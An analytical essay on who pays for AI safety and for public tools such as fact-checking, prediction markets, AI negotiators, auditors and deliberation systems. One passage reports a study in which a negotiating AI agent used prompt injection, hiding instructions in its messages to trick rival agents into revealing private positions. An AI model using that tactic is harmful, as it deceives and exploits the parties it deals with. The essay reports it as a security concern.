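AI companies build what their customers ask for, so the safety of AI depends partly on who those customers are. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), compares four markets: businesses, consumers, governments and the AI companies' own internal use. It draws on dozens of interviews with people in industry, government and research, but it does not measure how much more any of these customers would pay for a safer product, so its conclusions are informed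 reasoning about incentives.

Businesses are the most encouraging case because they tend to be cautious and people in the industry expect them to become the largest source of revenue. An electricity company that let an AI system run part of its network could face lawsuits and lasting damage to its reputation if the system failed. CNAS thinks such customers could start a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete to show that their models are reliable and that people can understand how they work. The public would get some of the benefit, since a model that follows instructions reliably for an electricity company should do so for other users too.

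This depends on whether businesses can recognise a safe product. Developers publish model cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks, but these have no standard format and seem to be written mainly for technical readers. Independent groups such as METR, which tests what AI models can do, also write mainly for researchers. A cautious business may therefore buy a riskier system than it wanted, or buy none.

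Insurers could give customers a reason to ask for tests by charging less to cover well-tested systems. But CNAS reports that some major insurers have begun to exclude AI from their general liability policies because they struggle to identify and measure the risks. Specialised AI insurance exists but is still undeveloped. The exclusions might lead some companies to buy better protection, or they might lead them to avoid AI.

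CNAS expects less from consumers. People may worry that an app will leak their messages, but they have little reason to worry that it makes cyberattacks on strangers easier. They also know far less than the company about how the product works, and experience with other online services suggests that few will read the terms. A developer competing for consumers may gain more from making its chatbot engaging than from making it safer.

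Governments have the strongest reason to care about catastrophes, because a government is responsible for everyone who would be harmed. They also buy enough to set standards for a whole industry. But a government may want an AI system to do things that its developer considers dangerous or wrong. CNAS cites the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on military uses of Anthropic's models, and warns that governments might use powerful AI to watch their own citizens. Governments can therefore push hard for both reliable AI and fewer restrictions on how they use it.

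No outside customer asks for safeguards when a company uses a model only internally. AI laboratories already use their own models to write the code for the next ones. CNAS gives the example of a biotechnology company that builds its own AI to automate biological research. The company might think it needs fewer protections because it will never sell the system, and secrecy would make it harder for others to notice a dangerous experiment. Fewer people can misuse a private system, but someone could still steal or leak it.

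### Security needs without a sufficient buyer

Theft matters most for the weights of the strongest models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. An AI company has good commercial reasons to protect its weights from ordinary criminals and competitors, but protecting them from a foreign intelligence service is far more expensive.

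In a 2025 submission to the US government, IFP argued that AI and computing companies were underinvesting in protection against the best state-backed hackers, and called this a market failure. If a company slows its research to defend itself against these hackers, a less careful competitor may overtake it. The company bears that risk, while much of the benefit of its security goes to the country. IFP therefore proposed that the government give faster permits for huge data centres to companies that agree to protect them to a high standard.

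AI models lose their commercial value quickly, which further weakens the company's incentive to protect them from theft. CNAS notes that within a few months of a leading model's release, there is usually a better model and a free one that performs about as well as the original. A theft might cost the developer only a few months of sales. The danger to the public also shrinks once a comparable model is free, but a state with a stolen model could do serious harm before then.

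Gordon and Loeb's model offers another possible reason for underinvestment. For the first family of functions described above, a company should sometimes leave its most vulnerable information unprotected, because even a large budget would barely reduce the risk. In one of their examples, with a potential loss of $400,000, protection is worth buying only if an attack's chance of success is between about 10% and 70%. An AI company that thinks a determined state would get in anyway might reason the same way and prepare only for weaker attackers, which would be sensible for the company but bad for everyone else.

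Many companies benefit from shared open-source code, but none is the natural buyer of security for it. Anyone may use and change the code for free, and companies build much of their own software on it. IFP cites an estimate that open-source software is worth $8.8 trillion to its users. Because so many companies rely on the same code, each can leave the repairs to someone else.

Businesses already sell part of the solution. Chainguard, which deals with vulnerabilities in open-source software, raised $280 million in October 2025, according to Fortune. A company like this can charge customers for keeping their software safe, even though the underlying code is free. This should get many popular components repaired, but it helps less with an obscure component that no customer has listed, or with users who can't afford the service, such as a small water company.

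Expensive improvements that everyone could copy are also harder to sell. Formal verification, for example, can rule out whole classes of flaws, but IFP notes that verifying seL4, a small program at the core of an operating system, took five years. Until AI makes such work cheap enough for a single user to pay for it, donors and governments have to fund much of what everyone shares.

Screening DNA orders for dangerous viruses shows most clearly how a company's potential loss can be too small to justify the security the world needs. Suppose a DNA synthesis company is worth $200 million and a customer uses its products to start a pandemic that does $10 trillion of damage. Even if courts hold the company fully responsible, it will go bankrupt after losing $200 million, which is 1/50,000 of the damage. Most of its customers are honest researchers who want their orders quickly and cheaply, and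 screening doesn't improve the DNA they receive.

Such a company might still screen its orders because its managers care about the danger or fear for its reputation. But screening costs money and can delay legitimate orders, so a company that screens risks losing business to one that doesn't. A law requiring every synthesis company to screen would remove that disadvantage. It would also give makers of screening tools the kind of customer that makers of attack-detection software already have, one that must protect itself and has a budget for doing so.

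## Who pays for tools that help the public work out what is true?

A fact-check takes hours, but anyone can repeat its conclusion in a sentence. Each person who hears it benefits only a little, so, as with other public goods, few people have a reason to pay. The publisher could put the fact-check behind a subscription, but then it would reach few of the people who believe the false claim.

Tools that judge what is true also have opponents. If a website keeps correcting a politician's claims, the politician may put pressure on its funders. Criminals dislike security software too, but they have no say over how governments treat the companies that buy it.

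Some of these tools depend on philanthropy, as these obstacles would suggest, but not all do. In October 2026, investors valued one company whose prices serve as public forecasts at $40 billion.

### What a forecast is worth to one trader and to everyone

*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) explains how the same knowledge can be worth a great deal to one person and nothing to society. Its main example can be told as a story about a large village of farmers. Each farmer has 100 units of corn now and will harvest 200 next year if the weather is good, which has a 60% chance, or 80 if it is bad. The farmers can trade promises to deliver corn next year only if the weather is good, or only if it is bad. A promise of one unit in bad weather trades for 0.5 units of today's corn, compared with 0.3 for one in good weather, because corn will be scarcer if the weather is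 bad.

One farmer secretly learns that next year's weather will be good. The farmer promises to hand over the whole harvest if the weather is bad, sells that promise for 40 units of today's corn, and trades those for about 133 units to be delivered if the weather is good. The farmer ends up with 333 units next year instead of 200, and the extra corn comes from the neighbours. If everyone had learned the news at once, nobody would have bought the bad-weather promises, and each farmer would have had the same 200 units as without the news, so the village as a whole should pay nothing for this forecast.

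The forecast becomes useful to the village once people can act on it. Suppose each farmer can give up one unit of corn today to add 2.5 units to next year's harvest, but must choose which weather to prepare for. At the original prices, they all prepare for bad weather. If the whole village learns that the weather will be good, each farmer switches and gains 2.5 units. A farmer who learns it secretly gains 137.5 units while still preparing for bad weather, because bad-weather corn sells for more until the others find out.

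In a village of 1,000 farmers, publishing the forecast would create 2,500 units of corn, while keeping it secret would create none. But the farmer who has the forecast would get only 2.5 of those units by publishing it immediately. Traders may spend heavily on forecasts that are useless to society, and there may be nobody willing to pay for a forecast that society badly needs.

Hirshleifer calls this kind of knowledge foreknowledge, because people would have learned what the weather was in time anyway. Discovery means finding out something that would stay unknown unless somebody looked, such as whether a new alloy is possible. Fact-checking is closer to discovery, since a made-up statistic can circulate for years if nobody checks it.

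Informed traders can profit by sharing what they know after they have traded on it. Suppose a farmer learns that the weather will be good and buys contracts that deliver corn only in good weather. Announcing the forecast then raises the price of those contracts. Markets can therefore make private knowledge public, but only if there is something to trade. Someone who discovers that a local politician misquoted a crime figure can't make much money by trading on it.

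### Platforms as customers for fact-checking

Full Fact, a British charity, checks claims in politics and the media. It also builds AI tools that find claims worth checking and match them with similar claims elsewhere. Its income was about £2.9 million in 2024 and £3.05 million in 2025. The amounts below come from Full Fact's *Funding*, which lists its larger sources of income.

| Source of income | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
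|---|---|---|---|
| Google, including money paid through the Tides foundation | £523,000 | £849,000 | £360,000 |
| Meta, including WhatsApp and Facebook UK | £380,000 | £353,000 | £407,000 |
| Individual donors, with tax relief on their gifts | £366,000 | £403,000 | £427,000 |
| Sales of AI tools | £11,000 | £93,000 | None listed |

Charitable foundations supplied much of the rest of Full Fact's income. Sales of the AI tools brought in only about 3%, even in the best of these years.

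Meta came closest to being an ordinary customer. Since 2019 it has paid Full Fact according to how much checking the charity does on Meta's platforms (Morris, 2025, *Full Fact responds to Meta ending support for US fact checkers*). But in January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop working with fact-checkers in the United States and let users add notes to posts instead, as Maher reported. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and had destroyed more trust than they created, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). Meta was still paying Full Fact for work outside the United States in June 2026.

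Google withdrew more completely, ending its funding for the Australian service AAP FactCheck and dropping ClaimReview, a system of tags that let search engines find and display fact-checks. It then stopped funding Full Fact. *Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss of £1m* (Tobitt, 2026) puts the loss at more than a third of the charity's income, including money from funds that Google supported. Full Fact cut 11 jobs, about a quarter of its workforce, and now publishes fewer checks.

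Full Fact thinks Google and other big American technology companies cut their support for fact-checking to please the US administration. In *The web just got a little harder to trust*, it also blames the race to put AI-generated content into search results. Full Fact lost money because of these decisions, so it is not a neutral judge of the motives behind them. But the timing fits its explanation, and the companies had less to lose than a hospital that stops buying security software. When a platform stops buying fact-checks, most of the harm falls on its users, so its demand can disappear as soon as buying them becomes politically awkward.

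Donors have replaced part of the money, but for different work. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation gave £400,000 for the first year of a benchmark that will measure how accurate and reliable AI chatbots are. Monthly donations have also risen, and the founder of a news-prediction start-up raised more than £1,300 by running a half marathon. Full Fact still owns and develops the AI tools it built with Google's support. Corporate money produced a public tool in this case, but was not a reliable way to keep its makers employed.

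### Notes that users write and rate

Meta's replacement for American fact-checkers resembles the system on X, where users can attach a note that corrects a post or adds context. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) explains that a note appears only if a large share of readers from across the political spectrum find it helpful. AI systems began to write some of the notes in 2025. AI-written notes need the same approval from human readers but can appear sooner, perhaps before a false claim has spread.

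The platform pays for the software, and volunteers write and rate the notes for free. This should cost the platform much less than professional fact-checkers, and the platform can answer accusations of bias by saying that its users decide. AI can lower the cost further. Forethought estimates that assessing a post and drafting a note would cost between one and ten cents. At ten cents, a note on a post with 10,000 readers would cost a thousandth of a cent per reader.

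Commercial demand has therefore produced a free tool that reaches people who would never visit a fact-checker's website. But the notes cover only one platform, and its owner can change the rules or switch them off. Some accurate corrections will also fail to appear because one political side refuses to rate them as helpful. Full Fact accepts that users can help moderate content but warns that, with a fully automated system, platforms could put profit before responsibility.

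### From fact-checking to managing reputations

The company Logically, founded in Britain in 2017, tried to make a business of fact-checking and raised almost £30 million from investors. *Logically*, Joseph's assessment of the company under an international code for fact-checkers, describes it as the only privately funded, for-profit fact-checking organisation Joseph had assessed.

Logically began with an app for the public. Its founder, Lyric Jain, recalls in Net Influencer's *How Logically AI Is Turning Narrative Intelligence Into A Decision Layer* that several hundred thousand people used the app around major elections, but few wanted to pay. Logically turned to governments and social platforms, whose budgets for moderating content grew until 2023. Jain says some platforms later cut those budgets by more than half.

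Meta and TikTok ended their contracts with Logically, an AI fact-checking company, and it went into administration, a British insolvency procedure. UKTN's *AI fact-checker Logically sold off in administration deal* (2025) reports that a company run by an early investor bought the technology and kept more than 50 jobs. A source quoted by BusinessCloud said fact-checking for platforms "was not an attractive business", and that Logically had already been winding it down to focus on companies and governments.

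Logically now sells these clients software for understanding and anticipating public opinion. It collects social media posts, news and the client's own data, groups the messages into narratives, and then simulates how different responses from the client might turn out. After a major outage, one publicly traded cybersecurity company faced more than two million negative messages within a day. Logically judged about 200,000 of them harmful and sorted these into 37 narratives and campaigns. Some came from angry customers, and others from coordinated accounts trying to push down the share price.

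Such a client has an obvious reason to pay. Jain says a damaging campaign can cost as little as $1,000 to run, while the company it targets may lose far more. But demand from these clients has turned a tool for the public into a private one, because the client controls the results. An investor who believed the fake messages will learn the truth only if the company chooses to publish it.

A client could also use the simulations to mislead people. For example, a company could look for the statement most likely to calm its customers, whether or not it is true. How well this would work depends on how accurately the simulations predict public reactions, and Jain claims only that they can indicate which outcomes are more likely.

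Companies that sell AI forecasts face a similar pull towards private clients. An investment fund will pay most for a forecast its competitors do not have. The seller must also convince the fund that the forecast is good, and Hirshleifer points out that anyone can claim to have valuable foreknowledge. The natural proof is a public record of past forecasts, so a company has reason to publish some forecasts as advertising, but much less reason to publish the ones clients value most. Metaculus, a public forecasting site where users do not bet money, has relied heavily on grants.

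If a system built for traders also forecasts other subjects well, a health ministry might rent it cheaply to estimate the chance of an outbreak. Someone would still have to write the questions, check the answers and persuade officials to act on them.

### Prediction markets have investors

On a prediction market, people buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 40 cents is meant to represent a 40% chance of the event. Traders pay for the exchange, but anyone can read the forecast for free. A trader with better information can place a bet and then announce the information, which can move the price in the trader's favor, as in Hirshleifer's village.

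Investors are enthusiastic about Kalshi and Polymarket. Kalshi, an American exchange, raised $1 billion in October 2026 at a valuation of $40 billion, up from $22 billion in May, according to *Kalshi Raised $1 Billion at a $40 Billion Valuation* (2026). Two weeks later it was in talks about another round at $65 billion, according to 金融界's *IPO前再融一轮！传Kalshi再启私募融资，估值冲至650亿美元* (2026). Polymarket, its main competitor, was raising money at about $21 billion, according to 董's *估值半年翻倍！Kalshi完成10亿美元融资，最新估值400亿美元*.

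Some tools for working out the truth do not depend on philanthropy. Kalshi's October funding round alone equalled almost a quarter of the $4.4 billion that cybersecurity start-ups worldwide raised in the second quarter of 2026, by Crunchbase's initial count. Kalshi is an exchange rather than an AI product, but its prices are public forecasts that AI systems can use and trade on.

But most of the trading is about sport. Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* breaks down the volume between July 2024 and April 2026.

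| Subject | Share of Kalshi's volume | Share of Polymarket's volume |
|---|---|---|
| Sport | 80% | 39% |
| Politics | 4% | 32% |
| Cryptocurrency | 7% | 20% |
| Everything else | 9% | 10% |

Later growth has not changed this picture much. The two exchanges' combined monthly volume rose from $26 billion in May 2026 to $53 billion in July, and Radde (2026), in *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July*, attributes most of the increase to sport. Kalshi said in October that its markets outside sport were bringing in more than $1 billion a year. Its total was more than $5 billion by mid-November. If the actual amounts are close to these figures, sport still supplies about four-fifths of Kalshi's revenue.

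These volumes overstate how much money people risk. Pew counts each contract at the $1 it would pay if it won, so a contract bought for five cents adds $1 to the volume. Such long shots are common in sports betting. *Parlays Propel Kalshi To Back-To-Back Volume Records To Open Football Season* (Ramsey and Gouker, 2026) found that combinations, which pay only if several predictions all come true, made up 61% of Kalshi's volume on the first full weekend of the American football season.

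Hirshleifer used horse racing to show how people who disagree can end up paying for information that society hardly needs. Suppose a race costs $100 to run, and knowing which horse is fastest is worth $5 to society because it helps breeders. An owner who is sure of winning expects to gain $90 from betting, which is not enough to pay for the race. But two such owners, each sure of a different horse, expect to gain $180 between them, so they will share the $100 cost of a race whose result is worth only $5 to society.

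A prediction market on tonight's football game may produce an accurate price, but everyone will know the result by morning, and few people could use the forecast to make a better decision. Bettors may enjoy themselves, which has some value, but people who say prediction markets can improve society's judgement have a different benefit in mind.

Political markets made up 90% of Kalshi's volume in October and November 2024, before it offered sport. But political traders do not necessarily choose the most useful questions. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) shows that traders on the two exchanges put almost $8 billion into the 2024 presidential race and only $4.4 million into that year's races for governor. The 2026 midterm elections drew $2.7 billion, less than the $3.1 billion already traded on the 2028 presidential race.

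Betting on existential risks has further problems. A trader who correctly predicts a catastrophe may not survive to collect. A contract on an event decades away also ties up money that could earn a return elsewhere. And if a government sees the price rise and prevents an outbreak, the people who bet on the outbreak lose their money, even though their bets provided the warning. Traders can still bet on smaller events that come first, such as whether a virus will reach a second country by June.

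Sports markets might help pay for more useful ones. Once an exchange has software, traders and a licence, adding a question costs little, and a market that is small by Kalshi's standards can still attract informed people. Kalshi plans contracts on the price of computing power, which AI companies could use to protect themselves against rising costs. Governments would get a free indicator of how scarce computing power is likely to be. In September, Kalshi was working with 500 institutions, which accounted for a quarter of its trading volume, excluding market makers (firms that constantly offer to buy and sell).

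Dependence on sport also brings risks. *Kalshi Series G Led by Wellington and Sequoia Values It at $40bn* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that Utah charged Kalshi and its founders in the same week that the company announced its $40 billion valuation. If an exchange closed because of legal trouble over its main business, the public would lose its useful forecasts too. Demand has made prediction markets larger than any donor would have paid for, but it has also focused them mainly on questions whose answers matter little.

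### Public tools without a buyer

Forethought describes five collective-epistemics tools and suggests who might use them first.

| Tool | What it would do | Possible first users or partners |
|---|---|---|
| Context notes everywhere | Add helpful context to misleading content on any website | Other online platforms |
| Rhetoric highlighting | Flag misleading sentences and misused citations | Writers, journalists, academic publishers, legislative staff |
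| Reliability tracking | Show how well a speaker's past claims, predictions and promises have held up | Finance companies, managers |
| Tests of AI systems' honesty | Compare how biased, flattering or manipulative AI systems are | Journalists and other influential people |
| Provenance tracing | Follow a claim back to the evidence for it | Makers of AI systems for fields where errors are costly, scientists |

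Running costs are an obstacle for some of these tools. Forethought's estimate for the rhetoric highlighter assumes that a person reads 30 pages an hour, with 20 sentences on each page, and that the tool makes five calls to an AI model for each sentence. If each call uses 1,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), an hour's reading uses three million tokens. At December 2025 prices, this would have cost at least $1 and possibly hundreds of dollars. Assessing one person's track record would have cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars. Either cost is small per reader if thousands of readers share the result, but then somebody has to pay on behalf of all of them.

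Forethought sees adoption as the harder problem. The tools do the most good when many people use them, but most people will not look for them. A "guardian angel" that protects people from manipulation might sell the way antivirus software does. The comparison is imperfect, because people eventually notice the trouble a computer virus causes, whereas misled readers feel well informed.

Developers could also build the tools into platforms and browsers that people already use. This avoids having to persuade each reader, but it lets companies decide whether to include the tools, and their interests may differ from their readers'. A news site has little reason to install software that highlights exaggerations in its own articles. The makers of unreliable content might also sue a tool's operator, or set up rival ratings that give them better scores.

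Experts could be easier customers than the public. Few people look at data from weather satellites, but millions benefit because forecasters use it. Similarly, a newspaper might pay for a tool that checks whether studies support the claims its reporters cite, and its readers would get more accurate articles without anyone having to persuade them to install anything.

At least one foundation has paid for a test of AI systems' honesty, Full Fact's benchmark. AI developers could afford to fund such tests, and those that expect good scores might want to. But a developer that expects a bad score would rather the test did not exist, and a tester that depends on developers' fees may hesitate to publish bad scores. Readers who want an independent ranking would each gain too little to pay for it.

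Forethought has sketched tools for what it calls strategic awareness, meaning an accurate view of one's own situation. One would answer questions about the future as well as the best human forecasters can. Another would explore the likely consequences of a plan, and a third would analyse public information as a professional intelligence analyst does. Governments and large companies already employ people to do this work, so they should be willing to buy private versions of the tools. Forethought wants everyone to have access, partly so that people can see when a powerful actor is serving its own interests. If only the powerful actor has the tools, it gains an advantage over everyone else.

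Reliability tracking is the clearest example of how a private version of a tool can leave out the public benefit. An investment fund might pay to know which chief executives exaggerate, because it trades on what they say. But the fund would keep the ratings to itself, so they would give the executives no reason to become more honest. Forethought expects most of the benefit of such tools to come from people changing how they speak once they know that lies will make them look bad. That requires ratings that voters, customers and journalists can see.

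## Who pays for tools that help groups negotiate, verify agreements and deliberate?

Attack-detection software works for a single buyer, but an AI mediator is useless to one side of a dispute if the other refuses to use it. Suppose five states are considering a mediator, and each has an independent 80% chance of accepting it. The chance that all five accept is about 33% (0.8^5), so the talks may well go ahead without a tool that most of the parties wanted.

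The parties also need to believe the mediator is neutral, which is harder if one of them paid for it. Companies that sell AI negotiators have avoided both problems by working openly for one side.

### AI that negotiates with suppliers

Pactum sells AI agents that negotiate with a large company's suppliers. A retailer such as Walmart buys the software and sets the agent's goals, and suppliers only have to respond to the offers. They don't need to think the agent is neutral, because they would expect a human buyer to favor the retailer too.

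Pactum (2025) announced in June 2025 that it had raised $54 million, bringing its total funding to more than $100 million. It had more than 50 large customers, and its biggest deal was worth $140.5 million. Its annual recurring revenue had more than doubled in a year, although SiliconANGLE (2025) notes that it did not disclose the starting figure. Maersk and Vodafone also use AI negotiators at scale, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). A competitor, Vertice (2026), says its agent has negotiated $500 million of spending in more than 4,000 negotiations, or about $125,000 each.

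These customers pay because they have many contracts that are too small for their own negotiators to bother with. Pactum's co-founder Martin Rand told Fortune (2021) that the average Fortune 500 company had $240 million tied up in inefficient deals of this kind. He also said one large customer had gained 2.8% to 6.8% in profitability on each deal the software negotiated. Both figures come from the seller, but a customer could test them with a $25,000 trial.

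Mistakes on these small contracts also cost little. Vladimir Keil runs Lio, another company that sells purchasing agents. He says in an interview reported by 鲍 in *a16z对话* that big companies used to ignore purchases below $50,000, so even an imperfect negotiator was better than none. Customers don't trust the agent at first, and a person approves each proposal. As they gain confidence, they let it handle larger purchases alone, but engineers stay involved in contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

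### Why treaties make a poor market

Diplomats have few chances to build trust this way. Vertice's agent has already completed far more negotiations than have taken place in the whole history of nuclear arms control. Mistakes in diplomacy can also do more harm, since a bad arms agreement may leave a state unable to defend itself, while a retailer that gets a bad deal on shopping bags loses only a little money.

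Rival states would also need a different product. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a system that gives each party its own AI delegate. A neutral mediator receives private information from all sides and looks for a deal that everyone would like, without revealing that information.

Even a neutral mediator would give the parties reasons to lie. Suppose a seller would accept $60, a buyer would pay up to $100, and the mediator always proposes the midpoint, $80. If the seller claims to need $90, the price rises to $95. But if the buyer also claims a limit of $70, the mediator finds no deal, and both lose a trade that would have benefited them. Forethought notes that, according to impossibility theorems, no mediator can completely remove this temptation without giving up some good deals. A good design can only make lying less useful or harder to do well.

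Delegates can also leak secrets. PYMNTS describes an MIT-led study of more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. Warm agents generally did better than ruthless ones, but one of the strongest performers used prompt injection, slipping instructions into its messages that tricked opposing agents into revealing their private negotiating positions. A leak like this would make a retailer overpay, but in talks between states it might reveal how long one side could keep fighting.

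Forethought thinks AI systems are not yet secure enough for high-stakes negotiations and suggests developing them in low-stakes ones first. Companies that buy Pactum's negotiating agents may therefore pay for some of the early development that diplomats need. These companies have much less reason to pay for a neutral mediator, because they want an agent that gets them better terms.

When a tool has only a few possible buyers, they can also push the price below what it cost to build. Suppose a company spends $50 million on a treaty tool that only two governments could use. Once it has spent the money, the governments can offer $10 million, and the company does better to accept than to earn nothing. Investors who expect this will not fund the tool unless the governments agree on a price first. The same problem arises if the only possible customers are a few leading AI companies that want to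 check one another's safety commitments.

### Checking that a rival keeps its promises

Forethought also sketches a confidential AI auditor. Two organisations, A and B, hire it together and agree on the questions it should answer. The auditor reads A's records and asks for anything that seems to be missing. It then reports to both sides its conclusions, whether it had enough access, and whether anyone seemed to be misleading it. A's data is then deleted from the auditor's servers. Such an auditor might confirm that a laboratory had not trained any model above an agreed size, without revealing how the laboratory's models work.

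Companies already pay for software that monitors their own compliance with the law. A bank, for example, may search its traders' messages for signs of insider dealing. It budgets for this because a regulator can fine it. The regulator can also demand records and prosecute people who fake them. Two rival states trying to verify an agreement have no such authority above them. The state being inspected might alter its records, or show the auditor a convincing copy of a data centre instead of the real one. It would also worry that the auditor was secretly working for the other side.

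Forethought suggests starting with prototypes that try to tell a real environment from a counterfeit one. More ambitious versions would let both sides check that the AI auditor's hardware runs the agreed program and cannot send out secrets. Forethought tentatively proposes some early uses, such as proving to investors that a company is viable without showing them its detailed accounts, or that a product was ethically sourced without naming the suppliers. These customers could pay for an auditor that reads records well, but they would probably not pay to protect it from a foreign intelligence service, just as AI companies have too little reason to protect their model weights from one.

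The six main tools in Forethought's sketches face different obstacles.

| Tool | What it would do | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Fast facilitation | Gather a group's views and propose a decision | Must work better than existing methods and resist manipulation |
| Automated negotiation | Find deals between parties' AI delegates | Security, and delegates that serve their clients' real interests |
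| Easy arbitration | Settle disputes quickly and cheaply | Trust in its neutrality, and recognition by courts |
| Background networking | Introduce people who could help one another | Privacy |
| Structured transparency | Check institutions' public claims against their internal records | Resistance from institutions, and possibly a need for new laws |
| Confidential monitoring | Verify agreements without revealing secrets | Very high reliability, even against deception |

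Forethought expects businesses to have good reasons to pay for facilitation, negotiation, arbitration and networking tools. It is less hopeful about structured transparency and confidential monitoring, which may need large upfront investments and would spread their benefits widely. It therefore thinks donors and governments should help fund them. Structured transparency can be especially hard to sell because the organization that holds the records may be the one the tool would expose. Such a tool might have revealed the failures behind the British Post Office scandal, in which a faulty computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions, but the Post Office held the records and would have had little reason to buy a tool that could prove it wrong.

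Commercial success would not guarantee public use. Forethought expects diplomats to adopt coordination tools more slowly than businesses do. Some tools could also need a lot of computing power, which would favor wealthy users.

### The Habermas Machine

There is good experimental evidence that deliberation tools can work. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested the Habermas Machine, a system that Google DeepMind built to help people with different political views agree on a statement.

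The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, usually in groups of five. Each person privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One AI model used the opinions to draft many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system used these predictions to simulate an election. The members then ranked the leading statements themselves and criticised the winner. The system used their criticisms to write revised versions for another vote.

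To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one person in each as the mediator. The mediators were trained and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. The other members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. The mediators were not professionals, so the result does not show that the system is better than a skilled diplomat. The system took seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes.

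The discussions also brought people closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of a group on the larger side of a question minus the percentage on the smaller side, so a group split four to one scored 60. The average score rose by about 8 points. One person joining the majority in a group of five adds 40 points, so the average rise was equivalent to one person switching sides for every five groups. Groups that only read one another's opinions showed no such change.

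In groups that disagreed, the minority averaged 29% of the members. The system's first statements gave minority views a weight of 29%, which rose to 36% after the criticisms, so it did not simply side with the majority. The main results held up in an online assembly of 200 people representative of the British population. After deliberating, participants tended to move in the same direction on five of nine questions, but their views on Brexit did not change.

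These conditions were favorable because the researchers had screened out questions likely to provoke offensive comments, and the participants had no power or money at stake. The system did not check facts, so a group that shared a false belief could agree on a false statement.

### Who pays for deliberation after the experiment

Google DeepMind does not appear to have turned the Habermas Machine into a product. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) still list who should train and run such a system as an open question, and ask whether people would take part honestly if a real political decision depended on the result. They suggest AI could one day help states agree on the text of international rules, but call this use more speculative. Every party would first have to agree to its use.

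Whoever runs a mediator must also decide what counts as fair, such as weighting every member's preferences equally or giving the most weight to those of the least satisfied member. Because these choices affect the outcome, a company could run its mediator honestly and still be accused of bias. Palomo Hernández examines the norms and values built into the Habermas Machine and what they imply for democratic deliberation.

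*Habermolt* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate on their users' behalf. By May 2026, it had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents. The agents save their users time but may not represent them well. Opinions within a deliberation were more alike when agents wrote them from what they remembered about their users (an average similarity score of 0.745, where 1 is the maximum) than when agents first interviewed their users about the topic (0.649). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions came from interviews, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a city using such agents might partly be consulting the AI model instead of its residents.

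Some start-ups hope to sell deliberation tools. One, Convexus, targets local governments, nonprofits and community groups, according to GeekWire. City and national governments buy participation platforms, but many community groups have little money for software.

Remesh and Polis use similar technology but have very different sources of income. On both platforms, participants write statements and react to other people's, and software groups the participants by their opinions. Remesh is a company that sells this service to organisations that want to understand their customers or employees. A client that learns why its workers are leaving gets much of the benefit itself, so it has a reason to pay. Polis is free, open-source software, so the nonprofit that maintains it, the Computational Democracy Project, needs money from other sources, such as donors or clients who want help with a consultation.

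Large technology companies sometimes pay for such tools and give them away. Google's Jigsaw unit has released free software that uses AI to sort thousands of public comments into topics and summarise where people agree. This costs Google relatively little, and it may improve the company's reputation and encourage people to use its AI models. Google could lose interest, as it did with fact-checking. Others could still use the software because its code is public, but someone would have to pay to maintain it.

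AI companies may also want the public's views on how their systems should behave. In 2023, OpenAI funded 10 teams to design ways for the public to participate in generative AI. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025), which draws on a review of the results and interviews with some of the teams, encourages other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry. An AI company that pays for a consultation can usually choose the question and decide whether to follow the answer, so participants have reason to doubt that their views will matter.

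### Customers who would misuse the tools

Some of the most eager buyers of coordination tools could be people society doesn't want to coordinate. Forethought warns that confidential tools could help companies fix prices, criminals organise and small groups plot coups. AI companies could also use them to collude against everyone else.

Demand for tools that verify agreements could be strong among companies that fix prices. Suppose three companies secretly agree to charge $12 for a product that would otherwise cost $10. Each can gain customers by quietly charging $11, and cartels often collapse because their members cheat in this way. A confidential AI auditor could read all three companies' sales records and report any cheating without revealing their customers' names. The companies would have good reason to pay for it, but their customers would be harmed by the higher prices. The same auditor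 could also help rival states trust each other.

Small groups already find it easier to coordinate, because each member has more to gain and there are fewer people to persuade. Better tools could help large groups catch up, but could also strengthen whoever gets them first. Forethought expects speeding up some versions to do more good than harm, partly because society could use them to organise against people who misuse them. It also thinks someone will almost certainly build these tools eventually, so careful developers should start early. But it is not confident about which versions are best and has seen no convincing analysis from anyone else.

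Forethought sees little potential for misuse in facilitation that everyone can observe. Verification between rivals cannot be that open, because it has to protect secrets. A funder could still require the parties to disclose that they use an auditor and to publish the questions they ask it, while their records stay private. Two states with a public treaty could accept this condition, but a cartel could not, because the questions would reveal the price-fixing.

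## Would the neglected tools be built anyway?

One reader commenting on Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's paper argued that epistemic and coordination tools will mostly get built by default, because politicians would like to know which policies will be popular, academics which papers will replicate, and executives how to close a merger. The reader thought the real gap was automated research on AI safety, governance and strategy, which companies have less reason to pay for. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt had suggested that around 30% of the people working on existential risk should focus on accelerating AI tools, but the reader put the figure closer to 5%.

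General progress in AI strengthens the case that the neglected tools would be built anyway, because a new model may do at almost no cost what a specialised tool did the year before. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives the example of automated translation, where deep learning made the earlier tools obsolete. If a donor pays for a forecasting system today, any chatbot subscriber might have access to one as good next year.

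One of the pair replied that these tools will have markets eventually, but that building them even a little sooner could matter, and that the most useful versions may not be the most profitable. The reader's argument also implies that safety research should happen by default, because whoever is winning the race to build powerful AI has an obvious interest in controlling it.

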